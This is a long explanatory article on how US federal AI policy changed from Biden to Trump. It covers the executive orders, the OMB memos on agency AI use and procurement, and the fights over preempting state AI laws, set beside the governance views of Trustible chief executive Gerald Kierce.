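# Gerald Kierce on US federal AI policy from Biden to Trump and what it requires of companies

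## Who Gerald Kierce is and how federal AI policy reaches companies

Gerald Kierce is the co-founder and chief executive of Trustible, a company in Arlington, Virginia, that sells software for AI governance. AI governance means the policies, roles, checks and records by which an organisation decides which AI to use and keeps it under control. Kierce also gives interviews about what AI regulation means for companies that use AI.

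Federal AI policy changed direction between Presidents Biden and Trump. Biden set out his approach in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, published an AI Action Plan that July, and has since tried to override state AI laws. A company that had begun a governance programme with the Biden order in mind then had to decide whether it still needed one. Kierce recommended such programmes in March 2024 and was still recommending them in March 2026.

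### From FiscalNote to Trustible

Kierce comes from San Juan, Puerto Rico, and has no technical background. Before Trustible he spent nearly a decade at FiscalNote, a Washington company that uses AI to track legislation and regulation for clients. According to the biography accompanying The Tesoro AI Podcast's *AI Governance and Responsible Innovation* (2024), he worked there in customer success, product marketing and corporate development, served as chief of staff, and ran the AI Solutions division as vice-president and general manager. FiscalNote listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in August 2022.

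Clients of a service like FiscalNote's learn that a rule is coming, but they still have to work out which of their systems it covers, who should check them and what evidence to keep. Trustible sells help with that work. Kierce called its product a kind of "TurboTax for AI governance" in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview for the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large American hospital systems. TurboTax is a program that turns the American tax code into a series of questions. He named the company's main markets as healthcare, insurance and financial services, which were all regulated long before they used AI.

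Kierce's views fit closely with his years at FiscalNote, though how much those years shaped them is partly inference. In the Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), a written interview, he said he had spoken to hundreds of companies and found that most of them mean well. In his view, nobody wants to deploy a discriminatory system, but companies lack the tools and skills to foresee the risk. He therefore thinks they need procedures for turning legal or ethical expectations into tasks that particular people carry out and can later prove they completed.

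In the same interview, Kierce argued that AI governance is good business, that regulation will require it, and that it is right. For the business argument, he cited a Gartner report in which 46% of organisations with AI governance frameworks saw higher revenue and 30% saw lower costs. Those figures show a correlation, and companies that already benefit from AI may be the ones that can afford a governance team. Of the three arguments, a change of president could weaken only the one about regulation. For that argument, Kierce cited the European Union's AI Act and, more loosely, new laws around the world, but he did not mention Executive Order 14110, then about five months old. He called governance "inevitable" and warned that companies that waited would pay more to retrofit it.

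Kierce has a commercial interest in this advice because Trustible sells software for the programmes he recommends. The company is still young. Bedford (2025), in *Startup Trustible Raises $4.6 Million to Lead in AI Governance*, reported that it had raised $4.6 million in seed funding, the first substantial round of outside investment, and planned to double its staff in Arlington.

### Why he looks at the use before the model

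Kierce told CHAI that "risk often depends more on the use case than the model", although people commonly think governance is mostly about models. This claim shapes his thinking more than any other. A use case is one particular application of an AI system, such as screening job applicants. His example was transcription. The same software can record a staff call or a conversation between a patient and a doctor, and the second use brings in medical confidentiality, the patient's consent and the chance that an error in the notes will affect treatment.

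This is a practical place to start for a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system it did not build. A hospital cannot retrain a commercial model, but it can decide where to use one, who checks the output and when a person must be able to overrule it. Kierce added that whoever checks the output needs training. The early adopters on a hospital's innovation team usually understand the tool's limits, but the wider staff who receive it later may not.

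Trustible's own founders have described some of the claim's limits. In 2024 Kierce told the Responsible AI Institute that Trustible chose models by performance, cost and risk, and that the risk was often hard to judge. The company had built ratings of how openly the big model providers disclose details such as data sources and toxicity. His co-founder Andrew Gamino-Cheong, the chief technology officer, said in the CHAI interview that vendors often disclose little about what changed between two versions of a model, so customers have to reassess a system even though its use has stayed the same. A model that invents facts more often than its predecessor makes every use of it riskier. Kierce's claim allows for this because he says "often" and "more", and it is best read as a rule about where a deployer should look first.

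It also matters for reading federal policy, because Washington has regulated both. Executive Order 14110 applied its safety-testing duty to the developers of certain powerful systems. The White House rules for agencies' own AI sort applications by their effect on people's rights and safety, which is much closer to how Kierce sorts them.

### His words, the company's and his co-founder's

The two written interviews are the best evidence of Kierce's own opinions. The Responsible AI Institute published one in March 2024. The other, from CHAI, is dated 18 March 2026, and the founders' initials show who gave each answer. The Tesoro podcast of 11 July 2024 has sections on AI regulation and on what its programme notes call the shift from responsible to accountable AI. Podchaser, a podcast directory, lists another conversation, which is undated. Its summary compares the future of AI development to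 that of medical devices, though the comparison may be the host's. Kierce spoke to Bedford mainly about Arlington's advantages for a start-up.

Every issue in the archive of Trustible's newsletter from January to June 2025 carries the company's byline, not Kierce's. The issues are therefore evidence of the company's position, though as chief executive he presumably agrees with them. Two of them, both signed "Trustible team", deal directly with federal policy. Trustible's *Understanding Reasoning Models* (2025), of 13 March, reported that the company had answered the government's request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. The company urged the administration to continue the work on AI standards begun in Trump's first term, and to learn from how standards had developed in cybersecurity. The request drew 10,068 responses, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*,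 the page where NITRD, a federal research office, published them. On 30 May, Trustible's *Moratorium on AI would have a negative impact on AI adoption* (2025) opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

Kierce does not appear to have published an article under his own name about any particular executive order or White House memo. In late 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, asked how it should carry out its tasks under the Biden order. Credo AI and Holistic AI, which sell software comparable to Trustible's, both replied, but NIST's list of named respondents includes neither Trustible nor Kierce.

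### Statutes, orders, memos and standards

Federal AI policy consists of documents with very different legal force, and a company that treats them all alike will either do more than it has to or miss a legal requirement.

A statute is an act of Congress that binds everyone it covers until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on AI, but older statutes still apply to it. For example, an employer that screens applicants with software must obey the Civil Rights Act of 1964 no matter who is president.

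An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. Executive Order 14110 touched many industries but placed its obligations primarily on agencies, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site for law firms' publications. A later president can revoke such an order by signing another. Trump signed one on inauguration day that cancelled a long list of Biden's orders and actions, including 14110, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. An executive order generally cannot set aside a state law on its own, so Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws works through lawsuits and conditions on federal grants, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported. Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) observed that the administration's later proposals to Congress could amount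 to a concession that only Congress can set aside those laws.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns many such orders into memos that give agencies detailed instructions and deadlines. The central memo of the Biden years was M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (OMB, 2024), which covered agencies' own use of AI. It remained in effect for more than two months after Biden's order ended. In April 2025, the White House (2025) announced two revised memos, one on agencies' use of AI and the other on their purchases of it. M-24-10 had cited acts of Congress as well as the president's order, which probably helps explain why the new administration replaced it rather than just withdrawing it.

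The voluntary standard that matters most here is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For the employer with the screening software, governing means deciding who answers for the tool and what risks the company will tolerate. Mapping means writing down what the tool is for, which applicants it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring means testing the tool, for instance by comparing how often it rejects men and women with similar qualifications. Managing means acting on the results by fixing the tool, adding human review or dropping it, and monitoring it if it stays in use. The framework isn't binding by itself, and NIST doesn't certify companies that follow it or fine those that ignore it.

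### Three routes to a company

The most obvious way for federal AI policy to reach companies is to impose a duty on them directly, but it has rarely done so. Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* (2025) describes a well-known duty in the Biden order, which required developers of high-risk AI systems to share safety test results with the government before release. The order was addressed to agencies, but it could reach private developers because it drew on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry in the interest of national defence. The duty lasted less than fifteen months. It applied to the companies that built the systems, so hospitals and insurers that merely used them had nothing to report under it and lost no obligation when Trump revoked the order.

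Far more companies meet federal policy as a condition of selling to the government. An OMB memo binds the agency, the agency writes a term into its contracts, and the vendor takes on the duty by signing. For example, OMB issued memo M-26-04 after Trump's Executive Order 14319, on political bias in AI. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, from a research service for government contractors, reports that agencies are to pursue "unbiased AI" in large language models through contract requirements and purchasing policies. A firm that sells a chatbot to a federal department will therefore find the principle in its contract terms, while a firm that sells the same chatbot only to banks will not.

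Some of the purchasing rules OMB issued in the autumn of 2024 applied only to the large agencies that must have a chief financial officer, and none applied to the intelligence services, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Vendors also have to fit the AI rules into general federal purchasing law. The Federation of American Scientists, in FAS (2026), found that the combination is hard for agencies and vendors to follow, especially on when in a purchase the risk assessment should take place. It also judged that the 2025 memo on agency use kept elements similar to Biden's but left more decisions to each agency. A vendor with several federal customers may therefore face several versions of the same requirement.

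The remaining route is through standards that others choose to adopt. Executive Order 14110 contributed to this route too, by directing NIST to write a variety of guidelines, including some for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults (NIST, 2023). In *Biden's Executive Order On AI Is Broad In Scope*, the private advisory firm Forrester told enterprises to assess their existing AI use cases against the NIST framework and to launch a formal governance initiative, although the order required neither. States can also give a standard legal weight. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to a company that found and cured its own violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may also consider what recognised standards recommend.

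Revoking an executive order does not end standards of this kind. Congress told NIST to develop a risk framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so the framework had a statutory basis before Biden signed any executive order on AI. NIST is still extending it under Trump. A draft concept note dated 7 April proposes a new profile, which would adapt the framework to AI in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The administration has, however, changed the consortium through which NIST works with outside organisations. Bedford's article lists this group, then called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, among Trustible's collaborators. NIST has since removed "Safety" from the name, revised the consortium's research scope and invited organisations to apply afresh (NIST, 2026).

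Kierce told the coalition's interviewer that Trustible came to CHAI because Trustible's clients kept asking whether it had seen CHAI's frameworks. Those frameworks are private and voluntary, and no federal order required the hospitals to ask about them, but a supplier that wanted the hospitals' business still needed an answer.

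## What the Biden order and OMB memo required, and what their removal changed

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave more than twenty agencies instructions with deadlines of 30 to 365 days, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. The political magazine The Dispatch put the total at about 150 requirements.

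The order directly required companies building "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and the results of their red-team tests. The term meant very large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, for instance by making it easier to design a biological weapon. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the White House applied the requirement to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

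The order affected other industries only through their regulators. For example, it required the Department of Health and Human Services to write a strategic plan for AI in health care within a year of setting up a task force. The plan would affect a hospital only if the department later turned it into rules or funding conditions.

Kierce doesn't discuss the order in his own interviews, but his company, Trustible, commented on it in its newsletter four days before Trump revoked it. In *Predicting the Future*, published on 16 January 2025, Trustible wrote that regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been active on AI partly because of Biden's order, and that it expected them to be "a lot less active" under Trump. The order can explain only part of the FTC's activity, because it only encouraged the FTC, an independent commission, to consider using powers it already had. Those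 powers come from Congress and outlasted the order. Trustible also pointed to Supreme Court decisions that had already limited what agencies could do, so if enforcement did fall, the revocation would be only one possible cause.

### M-24-10, step by step

The Biden policy affected suppliers mainly through M-24-10, the OMB memo of 28 March 2024 on agencies' own use of AI. One example of such use is a federal department ranking job applicants with a vendor's software.

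The department had to enter the software in an inventory of its AI use cases, update the inventory at least once a year and publish it. It then had to determine whether the use was rights-impacting or safety-impacting. OMB defined AI as rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential government services. AI was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. OMB also listed uses it presumed to fall into each category, including screening job applicants as rights-impacting. The department's chief AI officer could decide that a particular tool did not meet the definition, but had to document the reasons.

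Before using the tool, the department had to write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, expected benefit and risks, and the quality of the data behind it. If the vendor would not share the training data, the department still had to get a description detailed enough to judge the data. The vendor could therefore expect questions about where its data came from and whether the data represented the people who apply for federal jobs.

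Next, the department had to test the system under conditions close to real use. If it had no access to the model itself, it could submit sample applications to the system and study the rankings, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. Someone at the agency who had not helped develop the system then had to evaluate it. Because the use was rights-impacting, the department also had to look for unfair differences between groups, reduce them, and consult the people affected.

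After launch, the department had to monitor the tool, train the staff who used it, and review its risks at least once a year and after any significant change. It had to tell applicants when the AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them ask for a human review. A vendor that quietly replaced its model would disrupt this oversight. Trustible complained about this practice a year later, when OpenAI added powerful image generation to GPT-4o without changing the model's name. Trustible argued that a company might have approved the old version without accepting the copyright risks of the new one.

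Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet these minimum practices or stop using the AI. OMB could grant extensions, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* (2024). A chief AI officer could also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The Brennan Center (2024), a civil liberties group, objected the day OMB published the memo that agencies had "expansive discretion" to opt out.

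The NIST AI RMF was less central to these requirements than its reputation suggests. Biden's order told OMB to base its minimum practices partly on the framework, where appropriate. The memo made those practices compulsory but offered the framework itself as one source of further good practice, as Covington's *OMB Issues First Governmentwide AI Policy for Federal Agencies* (2024) explains. A vendor that followed the framework would have had many of the answers ready, but the memo did not require vendors to follow it.

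M-24-10 made only recommendations about purchasing. OMB added binding rules in a second memo, M-24-18, in autumn 2024. These began to apply after Biden had left office, because they covered contracts from solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*.

### From revocation to replacement

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled nearly 80 Biden orders. Agencies had carried out much of the AI order by then, according to Axios' *Trump rolls back Biden AI executive order* (2025).

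Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (King & Spalding, *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy*). It started a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 to fit the new policy (instruction quoted in Mintz, 2025).

On 13 March, Trustible called the January order and the later request for public comments "light on details" about what the administration intended for its AI Action Plan, which was reasonable at that stage. That issue did not mention the order's instruction to OMB, which was much more specific, with two named memos and a deadline. For a company selling to the government, this instruction was probably the more urgent part of the order.

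OMB issued the replacements on 3 April, ten days late. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI and M-25-22 covers their purchases. The Biden purchasing rules had been in effect for only eleven days, so agencies probably wrote few contracts under them. M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025 and exempts national security purchases, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

On 16 April, Trustible said in *How Will the Next Economic Downturn Impact AI Adoption?* that the new memos strongly encouraged agencies to adopt AI and were pushing them to restructure while the administration cut the federal workforce. It concluded that replacing people with AI would "underscore the need for robust AI governance procedures". The point about adoption is accurate, but the memos do not order job cuts, so that link is Trustible's interpretation. It is odd that Trustible, which sells governance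 software, did not mention the governance procedures already in M-25-21.

### What OMB kept and what it dropped

M-25-21 merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one, called high-impact AI. Under a similar test, the AI's output must be a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The applicant-ranking tool would very likely still qualify.

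| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Required | Required |
| Public inventory of uses | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Uses that need extra checks | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Checks before launch | Impact assessment, real-world test, independent evaluation | Impact assessment with independent review, test reflecting expected real-world results |
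| Unfair differences between groups | Separate duty to find and reduce them | No separate duty |
| People who receive an adverse decision | Notice and, where practicable, human review | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |
| Deadline to comply or stop | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Waivers by the chief AI officer | Allowed | Allowed |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that the new guidance on use resembled the old, and noted that the revocation had not dealt with what agencies had already done under Biden's order. The history supports this reading, since Trump himself had ordered agencies in December 2020 to compile AI inventories, a requirement Congress later wrote into law. Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* reported that OMB also told agencies to keep or appoint a chief AI officer within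 60 days and to convene a governance board within 90.

Civil rights groups saw M-25-21 as a retreat. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind* stressed that the original memo had directed agencies to assess civil rights harms. M-25-21 still names civil rights among the things agencies must safeguard, but it drops the specific steps for finding and reducing discrimination. The loss matters for the applicant-ranking tool because a test of overall accuracy can give a good result even when the software regularly underrates applicants from a small group.

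OMB replaced the minimum practices four months after they became compulsory and gave agencies another year to put the new ones in place. A department that had never tested its hiring tool could therefore get sixteen months more than Biden's OMB had allowed. M-25-21 also exempts small, time-limited pilots under certain conditions.

Waivers are weaker evidence of a retreat. The National Law Review lists them among the key differences in the revised memos, but the Brennan Center had already criticised Biden's memo for its waivers.

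The emphasis also changed. Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said in Fortune's *Trump administration's new AI policies require federal agencies to prioritize American companies* (2025) that the new memos treat failure to adopt AI at scale as a "bigger risk than improper use of AI". Agencies also gained more freedom to decide which uses count as high-impact. An official who shares that view of risk may classify fewer uses as high-impact, and uses outside that category are exempt from the extra checks.

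On balance, OMB kept most of the machinery and weakened the protection against discrimination. How much protection is left depends heavily on the agency.

### New demands on vendors of language models

The Trump administration has added its own disclosure duties. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality means it should not slant its answers towards a doctrine, and the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for or can readily see them.

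OMB turned this into purchasing instructions in memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, amend existing ones to include them. Vendors must supply "sufficient information" to show that they comply, but OMB told agencies not to request sensitive technical data such as model weights, according to CDO Magazine's *OMB Issues New Guidance to Enforce "Unbiased" AI Across Federal Agencies* (2025). In practice a vendor would provide its acceptable use policy, a model card (a summary of how the developer built and tested the model), guidance for users and a way for them to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, including how the developer trained the model and tested it for bias.

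Many vendors build their products on another company's model and will need some of these documents from that company. Trustible's April 2025 ratings suggest that the documents could be hard to get. Trustible graded 39 leading language models on what their developers disclosed, and overall scores ranged from 25% for Grok 2 and 3 to 80% for the OLMo models. Disclosure about data was weak throughout, and nearly a quarter of the models scored 10% or less in that category. Trustible chose the criteria, but federal suppliers now have to provide the kind of information it found missing.

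Neutrality is also harder to prove than many of the things M-24-10 covered. A department can count how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but it can't measure as clearly whether an answer about immigration is neutral. One agency may therefore accept a vendor's evidence that another rejects.

### Which companies' duties changed

In January 2025, the federal reporting duty for developers of the largest AI models ended. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models a month before release. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. The order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right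 Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out.

Federal suppliers' obligations have changed more than they have eased. Agencies still need evidence from them for impact assessments and tests of high-impact AI, though OMB no longer separately requires agencies to check for discrimination. M-25-22 directs agencies to guard against dependence on a single vendor, to favour American-made AI, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Suppliers of language models must also document neutrality. Arnold & Porter's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025) warned government contractors to consider what another January order, on "illegal discrimination", meant for the AI they deploy. A contractor that had adjusted a hiring tool to narrow gaps between groups would have good reason to take legal advice again.

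The revocation removed almost no requirements for companies that only use AI and sell nothing to the government. Arnold & Porter told these deployers that they "generally should stay the course" on governance, because Trump's order relieved developers and left the laws on deployers unchanged. M-24-10 placed no obligations on a bank using the same applicant-ranking software, and neither does M-25-21. The bank can still ask the vendor for the test results prepared for federal customers, and it may need them if a rejected applicant sues.

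## The AI Action Plan and the attempts to override state AI laws

A bank that uses software to rank job applicants had to prepare for AI rules from the states, not from Biden's order. Colorado passed the broadest law in 2024. It required deployers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care against discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact, and give rejected applicants the reasons and a chance to appeal. Most state AI laws are narrower, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, at least 38 states had enacted some AI-related legislation by late 2025.

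Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which is known as preemption. From May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried several ways to preempt state AI laws or achieve the same result by other means.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt was a clause in the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, an explainer from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The bank would still have had to obey the Civil Rights Act and any general state ban on discrimination in hiring, but Colorado could not have made it write an impact assessment. The clause set no federal requirements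 to replace the state ones.

The House narrowly passed the bill on 22 May 2025, and Trustible opposed the clause in its newsletter eight days later. It argued that a ban on state rules could slow AI adoption. It said that the public already distrusted the technology, that Congress was unlikely to regulate it soon, and that ten years without new safeguards might confirm people's fears. Trustible added that most enterprises want regulation because it clarifies their liability, and that American companies would still have to follow foreign laws such as the EU AI Act.

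The evidence for this was thin. Trustible cited an Axios Harris poll in which 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time. People who hold that view may keep using AI at work whether or not their state regulates it. The newsletter gave no figures for what enterprises prefer, and Trustible sells governance software, so it gains when states pass AI laws. The argument about liability is stronger, because without a statute a company may learn what counted as reasonable care only when someone sues. The moratorium never took effect, so nobody can check the prediction about adoption.

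Trustible thought the Senate's rules might remove the clause, since they limit budget bills of this kind to provisions on spending and revenue. Senator Ted Cruz avoided this by rewriting the clause as a condition on federal broadband money, but opposition among Republicans then defeated it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led that opposition, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices from AI imitation, and Trustible had listed the act among the laws the clause would very likely displace. Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions before she withdrew her support.

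On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the clause, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Cruz voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed, so the margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Hung concluded in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) that the debate exposed persistent pressure to centralise authority over AI. The White House returned to the subject within the month.

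### What the Action Plan offered deployers

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan makes more than 90 policy recommendations to federal agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* points out that the plan is not a law. Its recommendations affect companies only once agencies act on them.

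Kierce does not appear to have commented publicly on the finished plan. It continued federal work on AI standards, as Trustible had asked, though Trustible was only one of thousands of respondents. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, the plan assigned NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to develop evaluation tools for particular sectors. A credible public test designed for medicine would help a hospital that cannot inspect a vendor's model.

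The plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI RMF. That edit would leave the framework's four headings in place. The plan proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under supervision with some rules relaxed. Stanford HAI thought the sandbox proposal was promising but lacked detail.

The plan used federal funding to influence state law. It told OMB to work with agencies that hand out AI-related funds so that they "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions". In *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, saw this as a return of elements of the moratorium. But the two differ legally, because the moratorium would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its law, while the funding policy let Colorado keep the law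 and risk losing grants. Under the funding policy, the bank's duties would have stayed the same unless Colorado gave in.

### Executive Order 14365

Congressional Republicans tried again on 20 November 2025, seeking to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. They had not published the text when LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote about the attempt. The attempt failed in early December, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Congress Must Create Workable National Framework*, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

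Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported that the order promised action against "the most onerous and excessive laws" of the states until Congress set a national standard. Republicans remained divided. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that David Sacks, who then led White House AI policy, "completely misleads the President on preemption".

The order instructed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had until March 2026 to list the state laws it considered onerous. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) expected the list to include requirements for bias testing, impact assessments and transparency, the duties that affect deployers most. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their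 grants.

The order also directed the FTC to explain when a state law against algorithmic discrimination forces a model to alter "truthful outputs", on the theory that a company obeying such a law would be deceiving its customers. ZwillGen called this a notable reversal, because the FTC had previously treated biased algorithms as a legal risk for the companies using them. The effort to override state AI laws excluded those on child safety.

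None of this cancels a state law, because the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to make federal law. An agency's rules can displace state law only where a statute gives the agency authority over the subject. *Practical impact of President Trump's new executive order curbing state AI laws*, from the law firm Reed Smith, therefore told clients that state laws stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress preempts them. Another law firm's alert, Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI*, described the effect on business as "far more operational than legal".

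The task force still has to persuade a judge. One of its arguments rests on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. A law that exempted a state's own developers would probably be unconstitutional. But LawAI judged that the laws mentioned in the order, and the best-known state laws on advanced models, would likely survive such a challenge. The task force can also argue that existing federal regulations displace state AI laws, but that is difficult because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. The funding conditions are also limited, because they need a basis in the statutes that created the grants and a state can turn down the money.

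### Lawsuits, threats and new state laws

The task force had its first success in Colorado. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's AI law. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined xAI's case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court fully blocked enforcement, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Because the state had already agreed to the pause, the outcome is probably weak evidence of how the constitutional arguments would fare in a contested case.

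Colorado had doubts about the law long before the suit. Legislators had voted to delay it because of its costs and confusing provisions, and Governor Jared Polis had asked Congress to preempt laws like it, according to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. By late June 2026 legislators had advanced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one, and Jung expected Polis to sign it. The lawsuit may mainly have sped up a retreat that the state had begun on its own.

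Elsewhere the White House had some success against bills that had not yet passed. Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, after the White House intervened, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill met resistance because the state stood to lose $900 million in broadband funding. The administration let states go ahead with child protections for companion chatbots.

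In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier models. California's, Senate Bill 53, requires developers to publish updates on their security protocols and protects employees who report risks. All three states let developers meet some requirements by complying with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Congress could therefore harmonise some of the rules for developers without striking down any state law.

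No such standard exists yet. Trump's June 2026 order on early government access to powerful models is voluntary, so it has no binding requirement that could conflict with California's law. It also sets no expectations for deployers.

The frontier laws regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, while the law that the Justice Department has so far helped to stop set broad duties for deployers such as banks, insurers and employers. Deployers still have narrower duties. For example, an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions.

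The dispute over federal power was still going on in late November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since the December order and maintained that neither a president nor an agency could erase state AI laws.

### The bills in Congress

Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium, but she did not oppose national rules. She had objected to blocking state protections before Congress had passed its own, and in December 2025 she proposed a single national framework, as Schmidt reports in *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. The administration also sent Congress proposals.

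A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would write existing federal AI programmes into law and preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By December, members of Congress had made three more proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

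| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan House draft, June 2026 | Writes existing federal AI programmes into statute | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
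| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

Even the House draft might change little for a company that only uses AI. It would preempt state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A state rule on how an employer uses a hiring tool would probably stand, though courts might have to decide how preemption applies to a law like Colorado's original one, which regulated both developers and deployers. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes broad preemption without safeguards less likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) forecasts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the election but that a federal standard could follow.

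### The case for one national rule, and the case against an empty one

The argument for preemption starts with the cost of complying with different state laws. A start-up that sells a hiring tool in twenty states may need twenty legal reviews and several versions of its notices and tests. A large competitor has to do the same work but can spread the cost over far more customers. *Who Regulates AI*, by the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, makes this case and counts more than 1,000 state AI bills in a single year. Most bills never become law, so that number overstates how many laws companies must follow. Polis, a Democrat, raised a similar concern about his own state's law, warning that it would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI".

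a16z objects mainly to state laws on how developers build models and accepts that states may police harmful conduct within their borders. On that division, many rules for deployers would stay with the states. It resembles Kierce's habit of looking at the use before the model, but he offered that as advice to companies, and it doesn't commit him to any view on which government should regulate.

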